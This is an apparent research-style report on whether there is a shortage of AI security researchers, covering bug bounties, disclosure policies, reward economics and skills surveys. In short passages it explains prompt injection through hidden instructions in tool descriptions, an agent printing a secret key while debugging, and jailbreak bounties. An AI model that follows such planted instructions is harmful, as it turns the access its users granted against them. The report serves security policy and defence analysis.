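# The claimed shortage of AI security researchers, the skills they need and how they are trained

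## What AI security flaws are, who looks for them, and the claim that too few people can

An AI security flaw is a weakness in an AI model, or in the software, data and tools around it, that lets someone breach security, for example by reading secret stored data or running commands without permission. Companies that build AI systems employ people to look for these flaws, and outsiders look for them too, often for a reward. Since 2023, companies and researchers have said that too little money goes into the search and that too few people have the skills for it.

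How plausible it is that too few people can find AI security flaws depends a good deal on which flaws are meant. The term "AI security flaws" covers weaknesses that may have little in common except the product they appear in.

### Where the weakness sits

Every model runs inside ordinary software, which includes a server that takes requests, code that reads files and starts other programs, and settings that control who may log in. A mistake in this human-written code or configuration that an attacker can exploit is a conventional software flaw. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, cite one in OpenClaw, an assistant that users install on their own machines, where it can read files, run commands and remember earlier sessions. The flaw, which did not depend on OpenClaw's model, was in the part that runs commands inside Docker, a tool for isolating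 programs from the rest of a computer. It let a logged-in user inject commands.

The model itself is different because training sets its numbers, often billions of them, and no programmer wrote the rule by which a given input leads to a given answer. For example, an attacker who can slip messages into a spam filter's training data may teach the filter to let through anything that contains a certain odd phrase, and inspecting the filter's code would not reveal this. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks, of altered inputs that fool a model, and of ways to copy a model through its answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026), a draft for the US standards institute NIST, sets out an official vocabulary for the field, sorting attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A jailbreak, an input that makes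 a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, also works on the model. It is less clear whether a jailbreak is a security flaw, since a forbidden answer need not break anybody's secrecy or access rules.

Flaws also arise in the connections between a model and its data, tools and permissions. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker places text where an AI system will read it, and the system follows the instructions in that text. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) gives the case of a tool whose description hides such instructions. The model reads the description to learn what the tool does, and may then follow the hidden instructions using whatever access its user has granted. This can happen even when the code runs exactly as its programmers intended.

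Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) consulted 23 experts for *Beyond Predictable Paths* and divided the flaws in much the same way. They write that AI systems have the flaws of any other software and are also open to attacks on learned models. Agents, which use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, can be attacked in further ways, such as through false entries in their memory.

In real products, the layers are hard to separate. Akhond and colleagues read 342 reports of security problems with OpenClaw, some from Reddit and some from the project's issue tracker, and matched them against a standard list of software weakness types. They counted 521 matches across 59 types, concentrated in familiar ones such as access control failures and exposed secrets. In one case they reconstructed, a user asks OpenClaw to debug a project, and the agent searches the configuration files for the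 cause, reads a secret key along the way and prints it in its answer.

Akhond and colleagues classified the reports using a list of conventional weaknesses, which tends to turn up conventional weaknesses, so their results are only limited evidence that AI security is mostly conventional security work applied to AI systems. They also needed a second set of categories to describe how these weaknesses turn into failures of an agent, and they did not check which reports described something an attacker could really use.

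The layers also differ in what counts as proof, and *Securing the AI Agent* makes this its first principle. A server either lets in a stranger without a password or it does not, whereas a tester has to show that a jailbreak works consistently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has called machine learning flaws "often fundamentally different" from conventional ones, but considered it too early to know whether they would do as much damage.

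One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, said that the vulnerability lies in the AI system rather than the model, so the burden falls on whoever deploys the model. If so, much of the skill in demand would be in securing systems.

### Who looks, and by what rules

A bug hunter is an outside researcher who looks for security flaws and reports them, often for a reward. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for valid reports, typically more for more serious flaws. Some rewards from companies like Google have reached six figures, according to IT Brew. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) traces bounties to an early conflict between software vendors and outside researchers. Bounties let the researchers earn money from their findings, and responsible disclosure gave the companies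 time to fix a flaw before the public heard of it.

A company's disclosure policy is its published rules for reporting flaws, with or without payment. The parts that matter most to the hunter are the scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw the company accepts reports on, and the safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Somebody then checks which reports are real, new and serious, a step called triage.

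A confirmed flaw may then get an entry, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Each entry has a number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The Docker flaw in OpenClaw, for example, is CVE-2026-24763. Flaws specific to agents have begun to get numbers too. Pustozerova and colleagues name EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) and ShareLeak in Copilot Studio (CVE-2026-21520). *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that there is still no widely accepted standard for classifying AI weaknesses. A count of CVEs is therefore at best a rough count of AI security flaws.

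AI red teaming means testing an AI system by attacking it as an adversary would, usually for its developer or owner. According to Avin and colleagues, most AI red teams in 2021 worked inside large companies and government laboratories. People often learn red teaming, or compete at it, in capture-the-flag exercises, in which players exploit a deliberately vulnerable system to get a hidden string, the "flag".

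### Securing AI and using AI for security

"AI security" is also the name of a different job. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties and sells testing of AI systems, distinguishes the security of AI from AI for security. Security of AI means protecting a model, its training data and the tools it can call. AI for security means using AI to detect threats, sort alerts and respond to attacks on any kind of system. In a draft guide of December 2025, NIST used three headings, for securing AI systems, defending with AI, and resisting attackers who use AI.

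An analyst can use a language model to summarise alerts without knowing how to attack one, but figures about AI and security skills often cover both jobs. In a 2026 survey, the security company Darktrace asked the same 1,500 or so security chiefs, managers and practitioners about AI threats, agents and defensive tools, according to a summary published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The SANS Institute, which sells security training, reported that 78% of organisations had confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks in the past year, and linked human skills in detection and analysis to closing "the workforce gap". This gap is a shortage of people who can catch attackers, and the 78% figure does not measure how many people can find flaws in AI systems.

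Headlines further blur the difference between defenders and people who hunt for bugs in AI. *AI security skills gap widens across Black Hat USA* (Knight, 2026) reported a "quiet crisis" from the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, and the analysts in the piece discussed new roles that defenders need. *The State of AI Security* (Loukides, 2026) has "Skills Gaps" in its subtitle, but the article is about defenders who already use AI tools. There may well be a shortage of such defenders, but that would not show a shortage of bug hunters for AI.

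The two jobs overlap in the search for vulnerabilities in source code. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment for the US Congress, lists this among the tasks defenders can do with generative AI. The software around a model is also source code, so such tools can do part of the work of finding flaws in AI systems.

### Where the claim comes from

The question of skills is older than the claim of a shortage. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) drew on discussions at a February 2017 workshop in Oxford, attended by specialists in AI, computer security, drones and other fields. In an appendix of open questions, it asked what skills it takes to undermine AI systems, how those skills are distributed, and how far they overlap with the skills of building and running AI. People who plan red team exercises need to know who might attack and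 how skilled those attackers are. The appendix did not ask about the overlap with conventional hacking, which the later argument depends on, although the paper did note that learned models are still vulnerable to old faults such as memory overflow.

They thought systematic testing of AI systems in real use had only just begun. They wondered whether vendors would offer bounties for flaws specific to AI, and whether a third party might pay where vendors would not, for instance for flaws in popular open-source machine learning software. Nobody had yet claimed that there were too few people able to find such flaws.

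Two years later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) came closer to saying so. It recommended that AI developers try bounties for bias and safety problems, because outsiders had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal process for reporting them. It mentioned security bounties only as something else to explore. It also remarked in passing that few AI developers had expertise in areas such as threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how) and adversarial machine learning, and that the community of bounty hunters "might be too small" to give strong assurance about a system. It gave no figures for either group. It warned that a badly specified bounty could draw people into the wrong work and so harm the supply of talent the bounty relied on.

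In July 2021 Twitter ran a bounty of the proposed kind, for biases in the algorithm that cropped users' pictures. Later that year Avin and colleagues updated the 2020 proposals, writing that AI red teaming could grow naturally out of conventional red teaming but "requires new domains of expertise". The idea of a distinct skill had now been put forward, but no measurement yet supported it.

The claim took its present form in August 2023, when Protect AI, a Seattle company that sold security products for machine learning, said in a press release that security research had a "critical lack" of AI skills and expertise. Its chief executive, Ian Swanson, said that the intersection of security and AI "remains underinvested". The company was announcing that it had bought huntr, a bug bounty platform for open-source software, and would devote it to AI and machine learning alone. Huntr had a network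 of more than ten thousand researchers. Its first contest under Protect AI offered $50,000 and covered Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used software library.

Protect AI had an obvious interest in saying this. It sold a product that promised to detect threats and fix vulnerabilities, and customers have a reason to buy one if they believe there are many flaws and too few people to find them. The claim could still be true. The larger problem is that Protect AI gave no figures for the shortage. Its percentages came from the software firm Synopsys and concerned open-source code. Nearly 80% of the code in data and AI codebases relied on open-source components, and more than 40% of those codebases contained high-risk vulnerabilities.

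Its example was also an odd choice. Protect AI's researchers had found a flaw in MLflow, a program for managing machine learning projects, that let an attacker make the program load files it should not. At worst, the attacker could take control of a cloud account and steal the models in it. But this kind of flaw, called file inclusion, is a conventional software flaw that has long been familiar. Huntr's ten thousand open-source specialists were presumably well suited to finding more of them.

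### Four claims in one

The announcement contains at least four claims, and any of them could be true even if the others are false. For example, companies might spend too little while capable hunters are out of work, or they might spend plenty and find nobody to hire.

The claim that too little is spent on finding AI security flaws needs a standard for how much is enough, because low spending does not by itself prove neglect. The relevant evidence includes economic arguments about who bears the loss from an attack and who would pay to prevent it, what companies' disclosure policies cover and how much they offer for a flaw, and the record of attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues found relatively few documented incidents in live use, and cited studies in which attackers preferred phishing, stolen passwords and tampering with suppliers' software to sophisticated attacks on models. They still favour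 early defence, because an attack on a powerful agent could do great harm.

It is hard to tell from outside whether too few people are able to find the flaws. Surveys and job advertisements record what employers want, but a job can stay unfilled because the pay is poor. Public contests and bounty records, including huntr's later record, are better evidence of ability because they show who found what, though only among those who chose to take part. The shortage may also be of experience more than of people. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, which sets out work on protecting the infrastructure that AI runs on, puts people with experience in security engineering and research first among those it needs. The number of people required is also changing. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told IT Brew that he expected AI to change bug bounties within six months to a year.

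The best way to judge whether AI security needs different skills from conventional security is to examine what the finder of each flaw had to know. Interviews with practitioners and official lists of skills also help, though people's descriptions of their work can differ from what they do. The answer probably varies by layer of the AI system. If most of the serious flaws are in ordinary software, existing security researchers could fill much of the gap, and a lack of AI specialists would matter less than Protect AI supposed.

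Protect AI also presented huntr as a remedy, saying researchers there would "build new expertise" and find new professional opportunities. People who run courses, certificates and community programmes make similar promises. Testing these promises would require knowing what flaws people could find before they joined, what they found afterwards, and whether they would have learned to find them anyway. Counts of members or graduates don't include this information.

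## Why too little may be spent on finding flaws, and what policies and prices show

Underinvestment in finding flaws means spending so little that another dollar would prevent more than a dollar of harm to everyone affected. A company can spend the right amount for its shareholders and still underinvest once its customers' losses are counted.

For example, suppose a $100,000 search for flaws in an AI assistant would prevent attacks that would cost the company $60,000 and its customers $240,000. The search would prevent $300,000 in total losses, three times its price, but the company would end up $40,000 worse off for paying for it.

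Nobody can measure the real values of these numbers, because that would require knowing which attacks a search had prevented. The argument that too little is spent therefore rests on economic reasoning about who gains and who pays, and on what companies can be seen to do, such as which reports they accept and how much they pay for them.

### Who pays and who gets hurt

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. AI products seem especially prone to externalities because so many companies build on somebody else's model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) points out that a flaw in an AI application may lie in a model that the application's seller does not control. The company that can fix the flaw may then have no direct dealings with the people the flaw harms.

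The benefits of a search also spill over to other companies, because some attacks work on many companies' models. Organisations that receive a report of an AI flaw do not share it with others by default, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). A company that did share a report would be helping its competitors for free. Whether or not it shares the report, the amount it is willing to pay for it will reflect only the benefit to itself.

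Buyers also have trouble judging security. A hospital comparing two AI assistants can check the prices and try the features, but it can't tell which company has searched harder for flaws. The more careful company has higher costs and no easy way to prove that its product is safer, so it may lose the sale. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars whose defects only the seller knows about. A public record of fixed flaws is of limited help, because a long record may mean that the product is worse or that the company looked harder.

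Customers notice who releases a product first. The security researcher Ross Anderson described the software industry's strategy as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three". Piao and colleagues quote him and suggest that AI companies may be following the same strategy.

Open-source components are different because everybody uses them but few people pay for them. AI products depend heavily on such components, according to Synopsys figures quoted by Protect AI. If one company paid to search a popular library's code for flaws, every other company that uses the library would benefit just as much. Google runs a bounty for open-source software, but it stopped accepting product reports there in October 2026 after a surge of automated submissions, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

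### Why companies might spend enough anyway

A company bears some of the harm it causes, because customers may leave after a breach. A company with a valuable reputation has a lot to lose. In the invented example, if the attacks would also cost the company $50,000 in lost sales, its own loss would rise to $110,000 and the $100,000 search would pay for itself. The risk of losing customers is smaller when they never hear of the breach or when switching to another product is expensive.

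Low spending on outside bug hunters may also mean that a company looks for flaws itself, which its bounty budget would not include. For example, in November 2026 OpenAI said it was planning another internal "security sprint", in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would join its own staff and use OpenAI's models to attack its systems.

The objection that finding flaws is a waste of money if nobody can fix them is harder to answer. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security flaws, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which often come with a useful feature and need protections against misuse at scale. In a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, OpenAI similarly called flaws in models unsuited to bounties because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

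If that is right, paying for the hundredth jailbreak of the same kind would prevent very little harm. But a company that can't repair its model can still add a filter or remove an agent's access to email, though only if it knows about the flaw. So the first few reports of a new kind of attack could be very valuable even if later ones are not.

Fixing can be the bottleneck for conventional flaws as well. In October 2026, OpenAI published a five-stage plan for getting AI-found flaws fixed, drawing on experience with the programming language PHP. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that the plan lets a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Where maintainers already have more valid reports than they can handle, the next dollar would do more good going to them than to bug hunters.

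### What an hour of hunting pays

Bug hunters choose where to spend their time, and the rules of a bounty programme affect that choice as much as the advertised reward does. All the numbers in this example are invented. A hunter has the skills to look for either of two flaws:

- An AI flaw pays $5,000 and takes 40 hours to find and report. There is a 40% chance that the company rules it in scope and a 50% chance that nobody has reported it before.
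- A conventional flaw pays $2,000 and takes 15 hours. The chances are 90% and 60%.

The average hourly pay is the reward multiplied by both chances and divided by the hours. For the AI flaw this is $5,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 40, or $25 an hour. For the conventional flaw it is $2,000 × 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ 15, or $72 an hour. The AI work is also riskier because only one AI report in five earns anything. The hunter works 200 hours on average for each payment, compared with about 28 hours for conventional flaws.

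Several changes would narrow the gap:

| Change to the AI bounty | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| No change | $25 |
| The chance that the flaw is new rises to 60% | $30 |
| The reward doubles to $10,000 | $50 |
| The chance that the flaw is in scope rises to 90% | $56 |
| The hunter knows before starting whether the flaw is in scope | $62.50 |
| The hunter knows the scope, and the reward rises to $5,760 | $72 |
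| The reward alone rises to $14,400 | $72 |

A company that changed only the reward would have to nearly triple it to close the gap. With clear rules, a 15% rise is enough, because hunters stop spending 40 hours on reports that the company was always going to reject. The company doesn't have to accept any kind of flaw that it would have refused before.

In practice no rules could be that clear, because a hunter often learns what a flaw can do only near the end of the work. The example also leaves out people who hunt for curiosity or reputation. Still, it shows how a company could see a shortage of skill where there is none, because this hunter is able to find AI flaws but sensibly chooses not to.

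### Which reports companies accept

Piao and colleagues collected the best evidence on how clear companies' actual disclosure rules are. They studied 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities, taken from the market research firm Gartner's lists in nine AI-related categories. For each company, they looked for a disclosure policy on bounty platforms, through web searches and in security.txt files, a standard way for websites to tell researchers where to report flaws.

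They found no reporting channel for 96 companies, or 36%. About 40% of the companies ran a bounty, and 16% accepted reports without paying for them. The remaining 21 companies gave only an email address or similar contact.

The researchers then divided the 168 policies into 15 standard elements, such as scope and safe harbour, and searched them for AI-related terms. Only 48 companies, 18% of the total, mentioned AI flaws. Two of the researchers separately labelled 100 of the 422 passages about AI and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. One of them labelled the rest.

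Companies were most willing to accept AI flaws that resembled ordinary security breaches. The table shows how many policies explicitly included or excluded some of the main kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Included | Excluded | Share including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Getting around permissions | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
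| Poisoned training data | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Altered inputs that fool a model | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are based on small numbers of companies. The ten companies that included prompt injection are 71% of those that took a position on it, but less than 4% of all 264. The 40% chance in the invented example falls between the figures for jailbreaks and prompt injection, so it is at least not absurd.

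Among companies that gave reasons for excluding a flaw, eight said it had no demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said such attacks can't be reproduced reliably. Google said it excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a fair point about security, since the user hasn't gained access to anyone else's data, and it makes the low figure for jailbreaks weak evidence of neglect.

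Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles. They called 46 proactive because these companies told researchers in some way what to do with AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encouraged reports of AI flaws and explained what they wanted, often with examples or testing guides. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, added AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, which included OpenAI at the time, directed AI reports to a separate channel that paid nothing.

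The largest profile consisted of 115 companies whose policies did not mention AI. Such companies may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did not mention AI flaws in its policy, yet it patched one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. A bug hunter could not have known from the policy that Cursor would do so.

The remaining 103 companies make up the "restrictive" profile. The name is slightly misleading, because only seven of them refused reports of AI flaws. The other 96 are the companies with no visible channel for reporting flaws of any kind.

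The gaps were largest outside the famous AI companies. Among companies selling data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel, compared with only 8% of model providers. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot. But MLflow, in which Protect AI found the flaw it advertised in 2023, is very similar software.

Some companies were also slow to respond to research. In 2016, academics published the first attack that copied a model by using its answers, and in 2023 Google and Microsoft became the first companies in the sample to accept reports of such attacks. The real delay could be shorter, because companies may have accepted reports of some AI flaws under general rules before they mentioned those flaws specifically.

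The sample leans towards established companies because those are the ones Gartner lists. Smaller sellers that add a bought-in model to their product probably have less developed policies. Piao and colleagues could not see internal testing or the scope of invitation-only bounties, and they stopped tracking changes in August 2025. The larger limitation is that a policy doesn't show how much a company spends, and a company with a detailed policy may have nobody to read the reports.

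The 96 companies without a reporting channel are perhaps the best evidence of underinvestment. An email address for reports costs almost nothing to set up, although somebody has to read what arrives. Without one, a company may miss a serious flaw that a stranger would have reported for free. Piao and colleagues think many of these companies are young and put growth ahead of security.

### Permission to look, and somewhere to report

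Even when a flaw is in scope, a hunter may worry that the company will sue or close the account used for testing. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed that AI developers promise to protect good-faith researchers from both. Protection from account closure matters more for AI than for most software, because anyone testing a hosted model needs an account, and a researcher trying out jailbreaks looks much like someone who wants the forbidden answers. In 2025 Longpre and others also proposed standard flaw reports and a better system for passing them between companies.

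The same resemblance gives companies a reason for caution, since anyone caught misusing a model could use a broad promise as an excuse. A company can compromise by protecting only researchers it has approved, but then it decides who may look for flaws and what they may publish. OpenAI takes this approach in its programme for jailbreaks that elicit dangerous biological information. It selects the applicants, and under the terms of its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, a non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts and findings. Secrecy makes sense for dangerous biology, but it also stops other researchers from learning how the successful attacks worked.

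Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. The difference probably reflects the kind of company that mentions AI, since those companies' policies were more complete in nearly every respect. Even so, a third of the policies that mentioned AI had no such clause. A safe harbour that covers only testing within the rules may also fail to protect somebody working on jailbreaks, because most companies that mention jailbreaks exclude them.

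In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and their categories often did not match. A researcher whose attack worked on several companies' models therefore had to write it up several times.

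Only one of the 12 systems had any guidance for researchers on flaws involving sexual images of children, where possessing the evidence can be a crime whatever the researcher's intentions.

Longpre and colleagues propose a system, also called FLARE-AI, that is a single open-source form with six required fields. Users first enter what kind of problem they have found and then see only the questions that apply. They can download the finished report or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. Longpre and colleagues had to balance the wishes of people reporting problems, who wanted a short form, with those of the companies, which wanted details such as the exact version of the model and whether the user had reached it through another company's product.

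In the worked example, a form like this would cut the hours spent on each report and might help the report reach someone who accepts it. It would not change what any company pays, and it could add triage work for companies that already receive too many poor reports.

### What companies pay

Piao and colleagues found public prices for AI flaws in only 33 of the bounty programmes they examined. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for conventional flaws of equal severity, nine generally paid more and four paid less. Even the companies that generally paid more for AI flaws did not offer more for the most severe ones than for the most severe conventional flaws.

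OpenAI's bounties have risen quickly, mostly for conventional flaws. When it launched its bounty program in 2023, OpenAI offered between $200 and $20,000. It raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025 (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025).

A year later OpenAI (2026) opened a separate public programme for safety and abuse risks that may not count as security flaws. It covers prompt injection that takes over a user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks. The top reward was $7,500, according to Quinn at the news site DIGIT, compared with $100,000 in the security programme.

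In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security bounties again. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for good reports and for loyal bug hunters can bring the total to $172,000.

The base maximum had therefore not changed since 2025, but the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. That increase probably matters more to a working hunter, who can't count on finding an exceptional flaw.

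The price of a jailbreak can depend heavily on the programme. OpenAI pays nothing for jailbreaks in its public safety programme, but in 2026 it doubled the reward in its closed biology programme from $25,000 to $50,000. To earn it, an approved researcher has to find a universal jailbreak, which in the GPT-5.5 round meant one prompt that got the model to answer all five test questions.

Google first set out reward criteria for AI flaws in October 2023 and created a separate reward programme for these flaws two years later. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced the programme in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported a top reward of $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data through a flagship product, and $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data. McDade (2025) reports in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts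 Up To $30,000* that bonuses can raise the total to $30,000.

For comparison, Google introduced a $250,000 reward in November 2026 for flaws in the design of its cloud that give an attacker full administrative control (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*). Control of a cloud platform could threaten many customers at once, while a prompt injection may reach one user at a time, so the difference in rewards need not mean that Google undervalues AI flaws.

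Conventional flaws do not always earn higher rewards than AI flaws. Google cut its rewards for Chrome browser flaws in May 2026 and raised some of them again in October. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports a new base reward of $2,000 for memory corruption, a classic kind of software flaw, and up to $20,000 for high-impact bugs. Google's top AI reward is also $20,000 before bonuses.

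Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had revised its rules on AI flaws more often than any other company, mainly to change how it assesses and prices them, and that it publishes a separate severity table for AI. Anthropic had extended its bounty to weaknesses in its models' safeguards, which most companies' bounties exclude.

Rewards for AI flaws have been small. According to SQ Magazine, Google paid a little over $430,000 for them in the two years after it added AI to its reward programme in 2023. Google paid $11.8 million across all its programmes in 2024, so AI flaws accounted for roughly 2% of that year's rewards if the AI payments were spread evenly over the two years. Its total rewards were already over $12 million in 2022, before it had any AI criteria, according to Google (2023).

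The small sum that Google paid for AI flaws could reflect a shortage of people able to find them, but narrow scope and modest prices would explain it equally well.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

If too few people can find serious flaws, raising the reward should have little effect, at least at first. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, were well placed to test this with Google's internal records. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for flaws in its most sensitive systems, called Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same.

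The researchers compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. They counted only confirmed security flaws and removed duplicates, which left 957 flaws reported by 487 people. They also tracked two Google programmes whose rewards had not changed, to check whether reports were rising everywhere.

The total number of flaws rose from about 35 a month to 48, but the statistical tests did not clearly tie this rise to the rewards. The evidence was stronger for the most valuable flaws. Tier 0 flaws increased by three a month, from roughly one every three months. Flaws with reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7. The two comparison programmes showed no significant increase in any category.

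Economists measure this kind of response as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. The elasticity was about 0.2 both for all flaws together and for those Google rated high or critical in severity, which means that doubling the average payment went with about 20% more flaws. It was 1.3 for exceptional reports and 7.2 for Tier 0 flaws, but there were so few Tier 0 flaws that their true elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32.

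The increase came from a small group of unusually productive newcomers and from experienced hunters who turned towards the more valuable targets. About as many new people joined each month as before, and most of them never found a valid flaw. Wang and colleagues think the programme attracts both professionals, who respond to prices, and a larger number of people who come across flaws incidentally and report them for any reward that compensates them for the effort.

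The average payment per flaw rose from about $1,500 to about $4,200, still far below the programme's advertised maximum of $101,010. The average is a better guide than the maximum for a hunter deciding how to spend the next month.

These results suggest that some of the apparent shortage came from low rewards. People who could find serious flaws already existed, and more of them did so once Google paid more. The total number of flaws found across all companies may not have risen, because the productive newcomers may have left other companies' bounty programmes for Google's. Wang and colleagues could rule out only transfers from the two Google programmes they used for comparison. If all companies raised their rewards at once, they might mostly bid against each other for the same few people.

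The study also covers only six months, before AI tools became common in bug hunting, and other events in that period could have affected the numbers. It is mostly about conventional flaws, so hunters might not respond the same way to higher rewards for AI flaws, which may take different skills to find.

### Grants, papers and budgets

Companies also pay for security research through grants. OpenAI reported in *Security on the Path to AGI* that its cybersecurity grant programme had reviewed over a thousand applications in two years and funded 28 projects, less than 3%. Many more people evidently wanted to do this research than OpenAI was willing to fund, though some of the proposals may have been poor. The projects covered secure code generation and automated defence as well as prompt injection, so only part of the money went towards finding flaws in AI systems.

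Research output is another rough guide. Piao and colleagues examined 359 papers on AI security and safety from four major security conferences between 2020 and 2024, so the subject is well established among academics. Calculating its share of security research would also require the total number of papers at those conferences. Many of the 359 papers concern attacks on models, and few would lead directly to a report that a company could act on.

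These figures do not cover all spending on finding AI security flaws. Much of the money probably goes to companies' own staff and contractors, and disclosure policies and bounty announcements do not include that spending.

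## What surveys and job advertisements show about the shortage

Employers say they can't find enough people to look for AI flaws in-house, and they are advertising for more, as we would expect if there were a shortage. But most of the published figures are about "AI skills" in general, and most come from organisations that sell training or testing.

### Two studies from before ChatGPT

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. All eight researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells machine learning services. At each organisation they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, although in some smaller organisations one person did both jobs. They chose organisations with fairly mature machine learning, and ten of the 28 were in cybersecurity, so the interviewees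 probably knew more than most about attacks on models.

Even so, only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Three said they secured their machine learning systems, 22 said they did not, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. Kumar and colleagues also describe the 22 as lacking the right tools, which is not quite the same as not securing their systems. Their introduction gives the number as 25 of 28, apparently because they added the three government bodies.

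All 28 said AI security mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said the main threats were phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

These organisations certainly lacked knowledge, but most weren't prepared to give anyone the job, so they can hardly have been short of applicants.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning, mostly engineers, researchers and data scientists. Austrian public bodies and a Sardinian foundation paid for part of the research. When asked, 24 respondents (17%) said they had experienced a circumvention of their AI systems. The researchers then asked them to describe what had happened.

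| What the description showed | People |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as hijacked computers | 4 |
| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Grosse and colleagues thus counted five descriptions of attacks on machine learning from the 139 people. The true number could be higher, because some of the nine vague replies may also have concerned such attacks, and the researchers could not rule out a link between the data breaches and machine learning. Two of the five descriptions concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately. Asked about the most pressing security challenges in AI, respondents also mentioned conventional security problems more often than attacks on models.

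Without the follow-up question, the study would have reported that 17% of respondents had seen their AI systems circumvented, although only 3.6% described an attack on machine learning.

About 29% of the people Grosse and colleagues surveyed said they knew about adversarial machine learning, and 17% said they knew about all three of machine learning, security and adversarial machine learning. The shares are probably lower in the profession as a whole. The researchers recruited partly through an online community for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, and some people declined to take part because they felt they knew too little.

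Respondents who knew about the attacks also rated them as more relevant to their work. Grosse and colleagues could not tell whether knowing about the attacks causes concern or concern leads people to learn about them. If knowledge causes concern, training more people will lead more of them to report a need for training.

### AI as the skill that teams lack

The most-quoted recent figures come from *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) by ISC2, a membership organisation that sells cybersecurity certificates. ISC2 has a growing stake in the subject. In October 2026 it launched a coalition to map careers in AI security, according to *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026).

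In mid-2025, ISC2 surveyed 16,029 people responsible for cybersecurity at their workplaces. AI came first among the skills their teams needed, at 41%, ahead of cloud security at 36% and application security at 28%.

A team that needs AI skills might want someone to attack its models or someone to sort its alerts with a chatbot. ISC2 did ask which AI skills cybersecurity professionals need in order to advance.

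| Competency | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI in threat detection and response | 42% |
| AI in threat modelling and risk assessment | 39% |
| Defending AI models from attack | 35% |
| Securing AI in cloud and edge deployments | 31% |
| AI governance and policy | 30% |
| Data integrity and privacy in AI | 30% |
| AI regulatory compliance | 29% |

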